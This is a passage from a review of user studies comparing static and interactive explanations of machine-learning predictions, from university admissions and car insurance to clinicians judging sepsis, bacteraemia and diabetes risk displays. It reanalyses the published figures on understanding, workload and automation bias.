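One of the clearest results in favour of interaction comes from an online experiment on university admissions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people who were paid to do small tasks online to work out how an algorithm graded applicants to a master's course. About 70% of the participants knew little or nothing about algorithms. The algorithm was a linear model that used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to give each applicant one of four grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

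Two groups had interactive displays, in which they could change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. Two had static displays, in which they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

The test had 12 questions. Some asked for the algorithm's decision on a new applicant, and others asked which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three asked what would happen if an attribute with a hidden name increased. Hiding the name stopped people from relying on common sense, such as the belief that better grades help.

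| Display | Correct answers, out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart of weights | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart of weights | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people using interactive explanations answered about two more questions correctly and took 4.75 minutes longer than those using static ones. The averages in the table give smaller differences, about 1.6 answers and 4.3 minutes. The larger figures match a calculation that counts the list-only group among the static users. Even the smaller gain in correct answers is substantial, and the gain did not depend on people's education or technical knowledge.

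But the groups had different information. Static users without the chart saw 20 applicants and the decision on each. They could not isolate the effect of a test score unless two of those applicants differed only in that score. Interactive users could find that effect in seconds, and seven of the 12 questions were about the effect of a change.

The two displays with the chart make a fairer comparison. In a linear model, a careful reader could estimate each attribute's weight from the length of its piece of the bar. The interactive users still answered about 1.5 more questions correctly, which suggests that making a fact easier to get helps, even when it is already on the screen. But they also spent over four minutes longer. The paper describes this as time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", so some of them may have entered the test cases and read off the answers.

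An experiment on car insurance also gave people extra facts through interaction, but found no gain in understanding. In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) brought 80 adults aged 18 to 35, none with expertise in AI or insurance, into a university laboratory. Participants saw a fictional driver's insurance price, explained by cards that each showed the SHAP value of one feature.

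One group could also re-sort the cards and open a page showing the price at other values of a feature, in effect a response curve drawn as bars. Another group instead had extra text that explained how to read the cards, gave an actuary's reasons why each feature can affect a price, and stated that the model did not use gender. A third group had both. Everyone answered 22 questions with the display in front of them.

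| Display | Correct answers, out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP cards | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| Cards with exploration | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Cards with background text | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| Cards with both | 15.1 | 4.8 |

Exploration made people more satisfied but did not improve their scores, perhaps because of the choice of questions. These covered whether a feature affected the driver's price, in which direction, and whether it would affect another person's price differently. None covered what the price would be if a value changed, so people who had learned that from the extra page had little chance to show it. Scores were 1.15 higher on average across the two groups that had the background text, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

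Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people's decisions instead of their understanding. They ran three tasks with 1,296 crowdworkers each. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. The static display coloured the important features and gave the model's prediction. The interactive display also let people change features or delete words and see whether the prediction changed. It also listed the features with their numerical weights, so the interactive groups again had more information.

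Those groups did not make reliably better decisions. They rated the help as more useful in the two criminal justice tasks, and they took 12 minutes across the experiment, compared with 7 for everyone else. In an exploratory analysis, people with the interactive display were more likely to call age and race important and less likely to pick out the features that mattered most to the model, even though the display listed the features in order of weight. Groups shown the same information can therefore learn different things from it.

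In a pilot study, 15 university students either ignored the controls or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

The three experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues asked about the effects of changes, which participants with the interactive version could look up. Bove and colleagues mostly asked about information shown on the cards. Liu and colleagues asked people to predict events that the model often predicted incorrectly. In the pretrial task, the model was right about 68% of the time for defendants like those in its training data and 55% for younger ones, so even a perfect understanding of it would have helped only to a limited extent. None of the three experiments can show whether control is useful when everyone has the same information.

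### Holding the facts constant

Kölmel and colleagues designed their Karlsruhe experiment to answer that question. The 64 participants were students of technical subjects, about half of them in computer science, and nearly all had little or no prior knowledge of explanation methods. They worked with a model that sorted records into two classes using five numbers labelled A to E. The researchers generated the data so that A, B and C determined the class, while D and E were related only to each other. The labels had no real-world meaning, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge.

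Each student had 30 minutes to explore ten records that the model had put in the same class. They could choose a record and request ten counterfactuals as many times as they liked. Five sliders determined how readily the software would alter each feature. For the fixed group, the sliders stayed in the neutral position. For the random group, the software chose new settings at every request, with a 15% chance of ruling out changes to each feature. The third group set the sliders themselves.

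The students then took the three-part test of objective understanding described earlier, which included predicting the class of three new records and reversing the prediction for two more.

| Average | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Perceived understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
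| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Records opened plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per record | 65 | 114 | 52 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in their understanding scores, their satisfaction, or their confidence in their answers about which features mattered. The researchers had predicted that the random group would understand the model best, because it would see varied counterfactuals without having to set sliders.

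Control did change how the students worked. Those who set their own sliders were about twice as active as the fixed group, but moved through the records quickly. They also ruled out features more than twice as often as the random settings did, which Kölmel and colleagues read as an attempt to simplify the task. The user-controlled group reported significantly more frustration than both other groups, and significantly more mental demand than the fixed group.

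Perceived understanding was highest in the fixed group and significantly lower in the user-controlled group. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group had an illusion of explanatory depth. Alternatively, the students with sliders may have underrated themselves because the task felt difficult. The groups scored about the same, so the ratings can't show which group judged itself more accurately. Researchers relying on those ratings would have concluded that control made understanding worse.

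This experiment had only 21 or 22 students in each group, so its published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a drop of about 1.2 points to a rise of about 0.6 with user control, compared with fixed settings. The gain from interaction in the admissions experiment would be about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. This kind of control is therefore unlikely to produce a gain that large, but it could have a small benefit that this experiment missed.

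Most students had learned something and still had room to improve, since guessing would have scored about 4.7 overall if the part on which features matter gave one mark for each of the five features. The researchers warn that a model with so few features may have left little for students to learn from extra control. The paper reports an average of 2.45 for the part with only two questions, so the researchers probably swapped the labels of two sub-scores, which would leave the totals unchanged.

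The groups had access to nearly the same information, but not exactly. A student who ruled out changes to A, B and C together would usually have received an error message, because changing D and E alone should not move a record into the other class. That message would have been a strong clue to how the model worked. The random settings had about a 1 in 300 chance of producing this combination at each request, and the fixed settings could never produce it. The user-controlled group could therefore run a more informative test than the other groups, but still did not score higher.

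### What the Karlsruhe sliders did not control

The students' sliders guided the search for counterfactuals but did not change the record. A student who moved the slider for B therefore had to infer the effect of B from ten rows of numbers. Students may well have found this tiring and learned little from it.

Participants in Cheng's admissions experiment used sliders to change the applicants' values, as a clinician would with a what-if control. Kölmel and colleagues wrongly say that the sliders assigned weights to the features, which would make the two experiments very similar but with opposite results. The experiments tested different kinds of control, so the results of one can't refute those of the other.

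The meaningless letters are another reason for caution, because although they made the test fairer, they removed much of the prior knowledge a clinician would use when moving a slider. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that people may need a hypothesis before they can use the controls well, and a student has no basis for one about a variable called B. A nurse already expects lactate to matter and has an idea of how much, so she has a guess to test. Expectations are not always an advantage, though. The crowdworkers who judged defendants had expectations about age and race, and interaction may have reinforced them.

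### Adding charts without adding controls

If people benefit mainly from the extra information, more charts should help even if people can't interact with them. The kidney-injury study by Baniecki and colleagues partly tests this, since participants worked through a fixed questionnaire with no interactive controls. All 30 were data-science practitioners, from students to researchers, not clinicians.

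Participants reviewed 12 patients in hospital with COVID-19. A model had predicted whether each patient would develop acute kidney injury, and six of its predictions were wrong. Participants judged whether each prediction was correct after seeing one attribution chart, again after seeing a response curve for the most important feature, and once more after seeing a chart of Shapley values and a second response curve.

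The share of correct judgements rose from 52.2% with one chart to 65.8% with all four. Part of the rise came from people who stopped answering "I don't know", which counted as incorrect. Among those who gave a definite or tentative answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%. The share of "definitely" answers also rose, from 23.1% to 35.3%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the charts. Participants judged each patient three times, and no comparison group saw the same single chart each time, so some of the gain could come from having longer to think. The researchers also picked the 12 patients for whom three experts agreed most after seeing the full set of charts, which favours the full set. Extra charts did not always help. For one patient, accuracy fell when the first response curve appeared. Of the 21 participants who described drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental load of analysing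 so many explanations.

Other results, taken together, also make it plausible that a better static display would provide much of the gain that people attribute to interaction, although none of them cleanly separates the effect of extra information from that of control. In the admissions experiment, the chart of weights raised static users' scores by about 0.8 of a correct answer, roughly half the gain from interaction. In the insurance experiment, the background text appeared to have a larger effect than the exploration features. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bove's group on loan applications, in which people understood more when they could explore several counterfactuals than when they had only one.

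### When interaction gets in the way

An interactive display can also make information harder to reach. Lackner, Bill and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories*, tested timelines of the treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The timelines were made for patients and were not based on a risk model. The 112 participants were adults who took part online, recruited through routes including personal contacts, social media and patient networks.

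The researchers redesigned an existing timeline to give it clearer groups, more consistent icons and colours, and simpler wording. They then made an interactive version of the redesign, in which people stepped through the stages of treatment and opened further details when they wanted. Each participant saw one timeline and answered ten multiple-choice questions.

People who saw the redesigned static timeline scored 0.87 on average, where 1 means every answer was correct. Those with the original scored 0.82, and those with the interactive version scored 0.81. People with the interactive version also took longer than those with the static redesign (32 seconds per question compared with 26) and were significantly less confident in their answers (0.74 compared with 0.86). Overall ratings of how understandable the information was did not differ significantly.

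The gap between 0.87 and 0.81 is only about half a question in ten, and a timeline is a different kind of chart from a risk explanation. Still, the likely cause of the gap applies to both. The static timeline shows every stage at once, so a reader can compare two stages by looking from one to the other. A reader who has to step through the stages must find each one and remember it, as a clinician must when comparing several slider positions.

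Lackner and colleagues changed several things at once in each redesign, so their results can't show which change mattered. But they do show that the choice of static chart affects the comparison. The interactive timeline did about as well as the original static chart and worse than the redesigned one. A study that compared a slider with a poor static chart could therefore make the slider look useful when a better static chart would have been enough.

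### Clearing up a misreading

Editing an input can help people in a way that stepping through a fixed display can't. However, many participants in the bird study by Panigrahi and colleagues found the editable photographs overwhelming, partly because one edit could change the picture, the prediction and several parts of the explanation at once. Eleven participants had trouble telling which change had caused what. Participants varied in their knowledge of birds and machine learning, and the task was not medical.

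Even so, six people used the edits to correct their reading of a static chart. The chart had a bar for each characteristic, such as the colour of a wing, and the label was crossed out if the characteristic was not in the photograph. Sixteen people found this kind of chart confusing. One participant changed the colour of part of the bird, watched the bars respond, and realised what the crossed-out labels meant.

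A caption saying "Crossed-out features do not appear in this photograph" would probably have worked as well and faster, but a designer can only write it after discovering that people misread the chart. Editing lets people investigate a confusion that nobody anticipated. This may be an advantage of giving readers control instead of a fixed set of facts, because different readers misunderstand different things.

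The study can't show how large the advantage is. Participants spent only about two minutes with each explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that the interactive and static versions were not directly comparable. For example, the heatmap with a filter lacked the static heatmap's colour gradient. Six people had a useful experience, which is a good reason to run a controlled experiment but can't replace one.

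### Which arguments for sliders survive

The best-supported argument for a slider is that it provides facts a SHAP chart leaves out. In the admissions experiment, people who could obtain such facts answered more questions about them correctly. However, this result supports providing the facts by any means, and a response curve or a small table can supply many of them. The case for sliders is stronger when a model has dozens of features and too many combinations to print.

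The evidence so far is against the idea that people learn more because they explore more. The students who controlled their own settings explored about twice as much as the fixed group but understood the model no better. Activity is easy to log, so developers may be tempted to report it as a sign that a display works, but it shows at most that people used the controls.

It is still unclear whether people learn more from comparisons they choose themselves. The closest test compared the random and user-controlled groups in Karlsruhe, who saw the same kind of varied counterfactuals. Choosing the settings brought no measurable benefit, but those students had no expectations about the features and could not edit a record. None of these experiments gave all groups the same information while testing what happens when a clinician predicts the effect of a lower lactate, sets the slider and finds that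 the prediction was wrong.

The popularity of interactive explanations is weak evidence that they improve understanding. People were more satisfied with exploration in the insurance experiment and found interactive help more useful in the criminal justice tasks, but their results were no better in either case. People felt they understood more with interaction in the admissions experiment but less with user control in the Karlsruhe study, so even their impressions don't consistently favour interactivity.

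The evidence better supports the objection that control takes time and effort. Interactive displays took about four minutes longer in the admissions experiment and five in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The Karlsruhe students went through each record faster when they had control, but found the work more demanding. A few extra minutes may be reasonable when staff are learning about a new model, but they are much harder to justify for each alert on a busy ward.

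To test a lactate slider directly, researchers would need to show groups of clinicians the same predictions in different ways. One group could move sliders for lactate and creatinine, while another read a printed grid of the predicted risks. A third could watch a recording of someone else moving the sliders, which would give them the same facts in the same order without any control. The researchers would then take the displays away and ask about new patients, including some for whom the model departs from what a clinician would expect. If the slider group scored highest, control would be the most likely reason.

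## Static and interactive explanations compared with clinicians

No published experiment seems to have tested how well clinicians answer questions about a model after changing patients' lactate values with a slider, compared with clinicians who read a fixed or less familiar chart. Direct evidence is therefore limited and comes from studies that each lack some part of this test.

One of these studies, *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, did include questions with right answers. Twelve clinicians reviewed eight risk curves from a model that adds up a curve for each feature and allows for interactions. They correctly judged 83% of true-or-false statements about the curves, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and typically felt certain that they had understood. These curves are closely related to the response curve, and clinicians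 can evidently learn a good deal from them even when they are static. Clinicians using a slider would therefore need a fairly high score to show an improvement, but no comparable score is available.

People can also answer what-if questions without an interactive control. In *Petal-X*, Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues (2024) asked 88 healthcare students in Slovenia which of two changes, such as stopping smoking or lowering blood pressure, would reduce a patient's predicted heart risk more. Students with a new static, flower-shaped chart answered about four seconds faster than those with the standard colour-coded grid, which was also static, and the error rates did not differ significantly.

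Clinicians' limited time is one likely reason for the gap. Of the 62 people who started the survey by Brown and colleagues, the 39 who finished took an average of 48 minutes. Brown and colleagues still describe their study as one of the largest of its kind with clinicians. A scored test of a slider would take longer, because participants would need to explore the model before answering questions about new patients.

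### Sepsis predictions that were sometimes wrong

The closest comparison of static and interactive displays measured clinicians' decisions rather than their understanding of the model. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) built two displays for SepsisVision, which predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. The static display summarised which features mattered and interpreted them clinically in text. The exploratory display let clinicians question the model interactively and in several forms, though these may not have included changing a lab value.

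Seventeen people took part: six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics, and four other healthcare professionals. Each used both displays, and the researchers varied the order. With each display, participants assessed three patients. The system was right about two of them, one with sepsis and one without. For the third, it either raised a false alarm or missed a real case.

The researchers used the wrong predictions to measure appropriate scepticism. They also measured automation bias, the tendency to let a computer's advice override one's own judgement. The head counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

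| | Static summary | Exploratory display |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 85.9 | 71.3 |
| Correct final decisions | 72.5% (37 of 51) | 74.5% (38 of 51) |
| Appropriate scepticism | 65% (11 of 17) | 47% (8 of 17) |
| Automation bias | 24% (4 of 17) | 29% (5 of 17) |

The clearest results were that participants found the static summary easier to use, reported a lower workload with it and finished sooner. All three differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the experiments on students and members of the public, interactive control also took time or effort.

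Accuracy with the static summary and the exploratory display differed by one decision out of 51. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.7 percentage points in favour of the static summary to 17.6 in favour of the exploratory display, which is equivalent to between eight fewer and nine more correct decisions with the exploratory display. Accuracy might be the same with both displays, but a study of this size could easily have missed a difference that would matter in a hospital.

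### How average accuracy hid the harm

Participants moved towards the model's prediction whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose for patients the model had assessed correctly and fell for the others. Two-thirds of the predictions were right, so average accuracy across all patients mostly reflects the cases in which following the model helped.

The published totals show roughly how the two effects cancelled out. If everyone who declined a wrong prediction also gave the right answer, as they would in a yes-or-no judgement, the correct decisions divide as follows:

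| Correct final decisions | Static summary | Exploratory display |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (34 decisions) | 26 | 30 |
| Model wrong (17 decisions) | 11 | 8 |
| All 51 decisions | 37 | 38 |

With the exploratory display, participants made four more correct decisions when the model was right and three fewer when it was wrong, an overall gain of one.

If the model were more accurate, the harm would be even harder to see in clinicians' overall accuracy. If the same rates held for a model that was correct for 90% of patients, clinicians would be correct 75.3% of the time with the static summary and 84.1% with the exploratory display. However, they would accept 35% of the model's mistakes with the static summary and 53% with the exploratory display. Overall accuracy would be higher with the static summary only if the model were correct less than 60% of the time.

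The higher average would mean more correct decisions. But a clinician who always followed that model would be right 90% of the time, more often than either group. Clinicians improve on such a model only when they catch its mistakes, so a hospital needs to know how often they do. These rates come from very few decisions, and the calculation is an illustration that doesn't predict what would happen on a real ward.

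Average accuracy also weights every mistake equally. A clinician who accepts a false alarm may order unnecessary antibiotics, while one who accepts a false reassurance may leave a patient with sepsis untreated. The largest fall in accuracy, 40 percentage points, came when the exploratory display presented a false alarm. Because the comparison included at most 17 people, this fall represents a net change of two people out of five, four out of ten or six out of fifteen.

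### The three people behind the difference

Fredriksdotter and colleagues also divided participants by whether they had intensive care experience. Among those who did, 86% resisted the wrong prediction with either display. Among the others, 50% resisted it with the static summary and 20% with the exploratory display.

| Resisted the wrong prediction | Static summary | Exploratory display |
|---|---|---|
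| Intensive-care experience | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Less experience | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

These are the only whole numbers that fit both the percentages and the totals of 11 and 8. The difference in scepticism is therefore three people out of ten.

Chance could easily produce that result. Because everyone used both displays, the comparison depends on the people who resisted the wrong prediction with one display but accepted it with the other. There must have been at least three such people. If there were exactly three and all did better with the static summary, coin tosses would give a result that one-sided, in either direction, a quarter of the time. If there were more than three, some must have done better with the exploratory display, and the evidence would be weaker.

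The rates within each group are just as uncertain. A result of 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%, and 6 out of 7 with one from about 49% to 97%. Fredriksdotter and colleagues reported the differences by experience only descriptively, without testing them for statistical significance. A trial that assigned a separate group to each display and showed each person one wrong prediction would need about 40 less-experienced clinicians per display to have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 50% to 20%.

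The counts of automation bias raise another doubt. With the static summary, 11 people showed appropriate scepticism, four showed automation bias and two showed neither. With the exploratory display, four showed neither. If automation bias here means giving up a correct judgement after seeing a wrong prediction, the people who showed neither had probably misjudged the patient before they saw the prediction. The two extra people in this group with the exploratory display would then account for two of the three people in the difference between the displays, and neither display could have caused their initial mistake.

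Even so, an exploratory display could plausibly affect beginners differently. Clinicians who have treated many patients with sepsis can compare the model's prediction with a firm opinion of their own. Beginners may explore the display mainly to understand why the model is right, and become more convinced by each feature that seems to fit. The extra workload could also leave less attention for the patient's other results.

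The confidence ratings fit this account. With the exploratory display, participants' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the prediction, without a matching gain in accuracy. In an earlier sepsis study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions about real cases with AI advice, and explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI. Both results are reasons to measure confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, though neither shows that exploring a model causes misplaced confidence.

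*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) also raises the possibility that such a tool's usefulness depends on the clinician's expertise. DHInsights, a digital-health publication, reports that in a study of AI explanations for skin images, trained clinicians were much harder to persuade than laypeople when an explanation contradicted their own judgement. Clinicians and laypeople differ more in knowledge than intensive-care nurses and nurses from other wards do, so the study is only indirect evidence that expertise matters.

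Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple default display with optional interactive features for wards with mixed experience. Participants proposed a similar combination. The results on usability, workload and time justify starting with the simple display. The claim that exploration makes less-experienced clinicians less sceptical still needs to be tested in a larger trial.

### What else differed between the sepsis displays

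Only the static summary is described as including a clinical interpretation, so even a larger trial of the same two displays could not show whether interaction caused the difference. A clinical interpretation can itself make doctors more likely to follow advice, as Hur and colleagues found with orders for blood.

Fewer people accepted wrong predictions with the static summary, which would be unexpected if text simply made advice more persuasive. Text can also help a reader notice that the model's reasons don't fit the patient. Suppose the invented patient had just had a seizure, which can raise lactate for a while. Reading that high lactate suggests poor oxygen supply might remind a nurse of the seizure and make her question the alert. A bar labelled "lactate, 2.25" is less likely to do so.

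In a later paper, Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to separate such influences. They treat a clinical AI interface as a collection of cues, each of which can affect a decision, and examine eight types of cue in decisions about treating sepsis. To apply this principle to the SepsisVision displays, researchers would put the clinical text in both or neither, then add one interactive feature at a time. They could then see whether scepticism fell when clinicians gained a what-if control or when they lost the text.

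### The same explanations in a dashboard and a chat

Another small study, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), compared a dashboard with a chat assistant for a model that predicts heart disease from 13 features. Both gave access to the same SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and what-if changes. Users moved sliders and opened tabs on the dashboard, and typed requests in the chat. Both versions were interactive, so the study can't show whether a slider is better than a fixed chart, but it does show where people with health training get lost when a display contains all of these tools.

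The researchers recruited ten people and excluded five whose answers suggested that they had used AI or taken part improperly for the payment. The remaining five were mostly students of medicine, physiotherapy and public health, but also included a radiotherapist. They worked online without supervision and answered six questions with each interface, about different patients.

| Answered as intended, out of 5 | Chat assistant | Dashboard |
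|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction for one patient | 5 | 5 |
| The effect of changing one feature | 5 | 5 |
| The feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction | 4 | 0 |

All participants correctly answered the question about a changed feature with both interfaces. They could still use the what-if tool while answering, so this shows only that people with little technical training can operate either version. Because everyone answered correctly, the question also can't be used to tell which interface is better.

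Participants identified the most important feature more accurately with the chat assistant than with the dashboard. All five participants using the dashboard named thalassaemia status, which matters most to the model across all patients, instead of the feature that contributed most for the patient in question. The dashboard showed the overall and patient-specific rankings in neighbouring panels. The chat assistant presented the patient's own attributions directly, and four people using it named the right feature.

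The two rankings can easily disagree. The invented patient has SHAP shares of 2.25 for lactate and 1.55 for creatinine. Suppose the only other patient on the ward has a lactate of 2 and a creatinine of 4, with shares of 1.25 and 3.15. Creatinine then has the higher ward average, at 2.35 compared with 1.75 for lactate. A nurse who answered from the ward chart would name the wrong feature for the invented patient, even if she read the chart correctly.

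Two participants may also have been looking at the patient's own chart and wondering whether the baseline counted as a feature. One wrote, "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me." Another answered "thal = 3.0" and thought the population average should probably be left out. A ranking for the whole model would not include one patient's value of 3.0, and "average of population" sounds like the baseline from which SHAP starts. If these two were confused in this way, separating the panels would not be enough, and the baseline would need a clearer label.

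Three participants suggested improvements, mostly to the dashboard. These included a button to restore the patient's original values, units and reference ranges beside the inputs, and clearer feedback when a what-if change alters the prediction. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the dashboard's main weakness was how it showed such changes, not the explanation methods.

If a display replaces the invented patient's 69.0% with 45.0%, the clinician has to remember the first figure and notice that the second is below the alert line. A better display would keep both on the screen: "Recorded values: 69.0%, alert. With lactate at 3: 45.0%, no alert."

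One participant noted that the tool showed cholesterol in mg/dL, while Estonian doctors use mmol/L. A slider loses the advantage of familiar units if a clinician has to convert 240 mg/dL to 6.2 mmol/L to interpret it. The same participant said that Estonian family doctors don't have access to one of the model's features, a count of major blood vessels seen on an X-ray scan. They could move that slider, but they would have no real value to start from.

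Participants rated the chat assistant higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. Trust ratings were about equal, and the participant with the most clinical experience gave the two interfaces the same ratings. But when asked to describe the model, one person named the language model that ran the chat instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. Someone can therefore find a conversation clear without knowing which program produced the risk.

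All three participants who gave follow-up interviews wanted the chat and the dashboard combined. This is a useful suggestion for designers, but the study had only five participants, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. Barbu and colleagues also cite a larger study by Samimi and colleagues, in which 30 healthcare professionals used a diabetes-risk display with a built-in chat. Conversation supported clearer understanding, but the study had no comparison group using a dashboard with the same explanations.

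### When "interactive" meant typing in values

Katzburg, Bitan and colleagues (2024) used "interactive" in a quite different sense in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*. They asked 47 intensive-care physicians from five Israeli hospitals to use a simulated system that predicts bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). Each physician read three written cases, asked for the system's prediction and said whether they agreed with it.

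In the interactive version, physicians had to copy the patient's current measurements from the written case into the system before they could see the charts or the prediction. In the non-interactive version, the measurements were already filled in. A third version, also non-interactive, replaced the usual clinical measurements with the algorithm's ten most important features. The researchers assigned 15 or 16 physicians to each version.

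For the invented patient, a nurse using the interactive version would enter a lactate of 4 and a creatinine of 2 and then see the 69.0% risk. She would learn no more about the model than a colleague who saw the values already filled in. To learn how a lactate of 3 would change the risk, she would have to enter a value the patient did not have, and the task gave physicians no reason to do that.

Physicians agreed with the system at similar rates in all three versions. With groups this small, the researchers could reliably have detected only a large difference, of about one standard deviation. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the interactive and non-interactive versions either.

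Physicians who rated the system as more interactive trusted it more, whichever version they had used. Katzburg and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that interactivity increases trust. But the physicians gave both ratings after the task, and someone who liked the system may have rated it highly on both. Only the comparison between versions tests the effect of the design, and it showed no significant difference.

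The researchers suggest that copying in numbers may have seemed dull or redundant, or that the versions may not have differed enough. Even the non-interactive versions let physicians explore the charts and required them to press a button to get the prediction.

The version that listed the algorithm's own features received lower trust ratings than those showing the usual clinical measurements, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Physicians do not normally use those features to assess a patient, so the list may have confused them or given them good reason to doubt the system. Lower trust would be a problem only if the system deserved more trust than physicians gave it.

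The simulation could not measure appropriate scepticism because all the predictions were right. A physician who agreed with every prediction would have been right every time. If typing in the values had made physicians accept predictions without thinking, agreement would have risen and the design would have looked successful. Fredriksdotter and colleagues could detect this problem only because they included wrong predictions.

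A clinician's trust in an AI can also be a poor guide to whether they agree with it. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. The rest must come from other factors, such as the difficulty of the case or the dermatologist's own opinion of it. A display that raises trust ratings may therefore have little effect on what clinicians do.

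The more interactive versions in the three studies have little in common, so there is little basis for averaging the studies' results, even though a search for "interactive explanations for clinicians" could easily find all three.

| Study | Version called interactive | Comparison | Could users change a value and see a new risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksdotter and colleagues | Interactive questions to the model | Static summary with clinical text | Unclear |
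| Barbu and colleagues | Dashboard with sliders | Chat assistant with the same methods | Yes, with both |
| Katzburg and colleagues | Typing in recorded measurements | Measurements already filled in | Not as part of the task |

There was no effect in the bacteraemia simulation, but nobody in it used a slider to explore a change, so it is not evidence that sliders are harmless. Averaging its result with the sepsis results would make the fall in scepticism look smaller without improving the estimate. Before combining such studies, a reviewer would need to record what users could change and what the software recalculated in response, then compare only displays that match on both.

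## How interactive displays have been designed for clinicians

Designers of an interactive risk display have to decide what clinicians see first, which values they can change and how much text to put beside the charts. The comparisons between static and interactive versions offer little guidance on these choices. Four teams have built such displays and tested them with clinicians or trainees, but none varied one design choice while holding the others constant. Their studies are therefore more useful for finding faults in a display than for identifying which choice made it work.

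*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes AICare, which estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying twins or more will give birth early. Chan and colleagues first described GutGPT, a Yale system that estimates whether a patient with bleeding in the upper gut will need hospital treatment or die within 30 days. In *Human-Algorithmic Interaction*, Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 31 trainees who had used GutGPT.

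The other two displays show the estimated risk of type 2 diabetes. Bhattacharya and colleagues built one for nurses and physicians to use with their patients. Samimi and colleagues reused parts of that design and added a chatbot (*Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, 2025).

| Display | Who tried it | Could users change a patient's values? | Evidence |
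|---|---|---|---|
| AICare | 16 kidney and obstetrics staff, including students | No | Scores, ratings, screen recordings, interviews |
| GutGPT | 31 trainee doctors and medical students | Yes, with sliders | Ratings, interviews |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 11 health professionals, then 45 more and 51 patients | Yes, on the charts | Task questions, ratings, interviews |
| Samimi and colleagues | 30 health professionals | The display suggested changes | Ratings, written answers, usage logs |

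### What appears first

The kidney doctors and obstetricians who advised AICare's developers rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the patient had reached that level of risk. AICare's main screen therefore plots the predicted risk at each past visit as a curve, with the most influential lab values drawn over it. The screen also includes a list of risk factors and a short written summary.

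This curve is easy to confuse with a response curve. Suppose the invented patient's lactate was 3 yesterday and 4 today, with creatinine at 2 on both days. A curve like AICare's would rise from 45.0% to 69.0%, and both points would be predictions from real measurements. The patient's response curve includes the same two figures, but its 45.0% is a prediction for a hypothetical patient. A display that offers both needs to label AICare's kind of curve as history and the response curve as "what if".

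In the AICare study, each clinician assessed ten real patients from past records, five using AICare and five using a static summary that contained the same patient data but no predictions.

| Average | Static record | AICare | Clinicians measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 0 to 100 (rating) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (rating) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 |
| Correct assessments (score) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 |
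| Seconds per patient | 113 | 118 | 12 |

The improvements in workload and confidence were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy and time were not. Because only AICare included a prediction, the study can't show whether the lighter workload came from the interactive charts, the written summary or the risk estimate itself.

The evidence that accuracy was unchanged is also weak. It comes from eight people at one hospital, and the reported percentages correspond to 25 correct assessments out of 40 without AICare and 29 out of 40 with it. The five staff classed as senior went from 14 correct out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors went from 11 out of 15 to 9. Neither change was statistically significant. There is some doubt about which patients they assessed, because the study lists five deaths and five survivors at that hospital, but the model's published error rates for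 those ten patients fit three deaths and seven survivors.

Clinicians were more confident with AICare, but the researchers did not report confidence separately for right and wrong assessments, so it is unclear how much of the extra confidence was justified.

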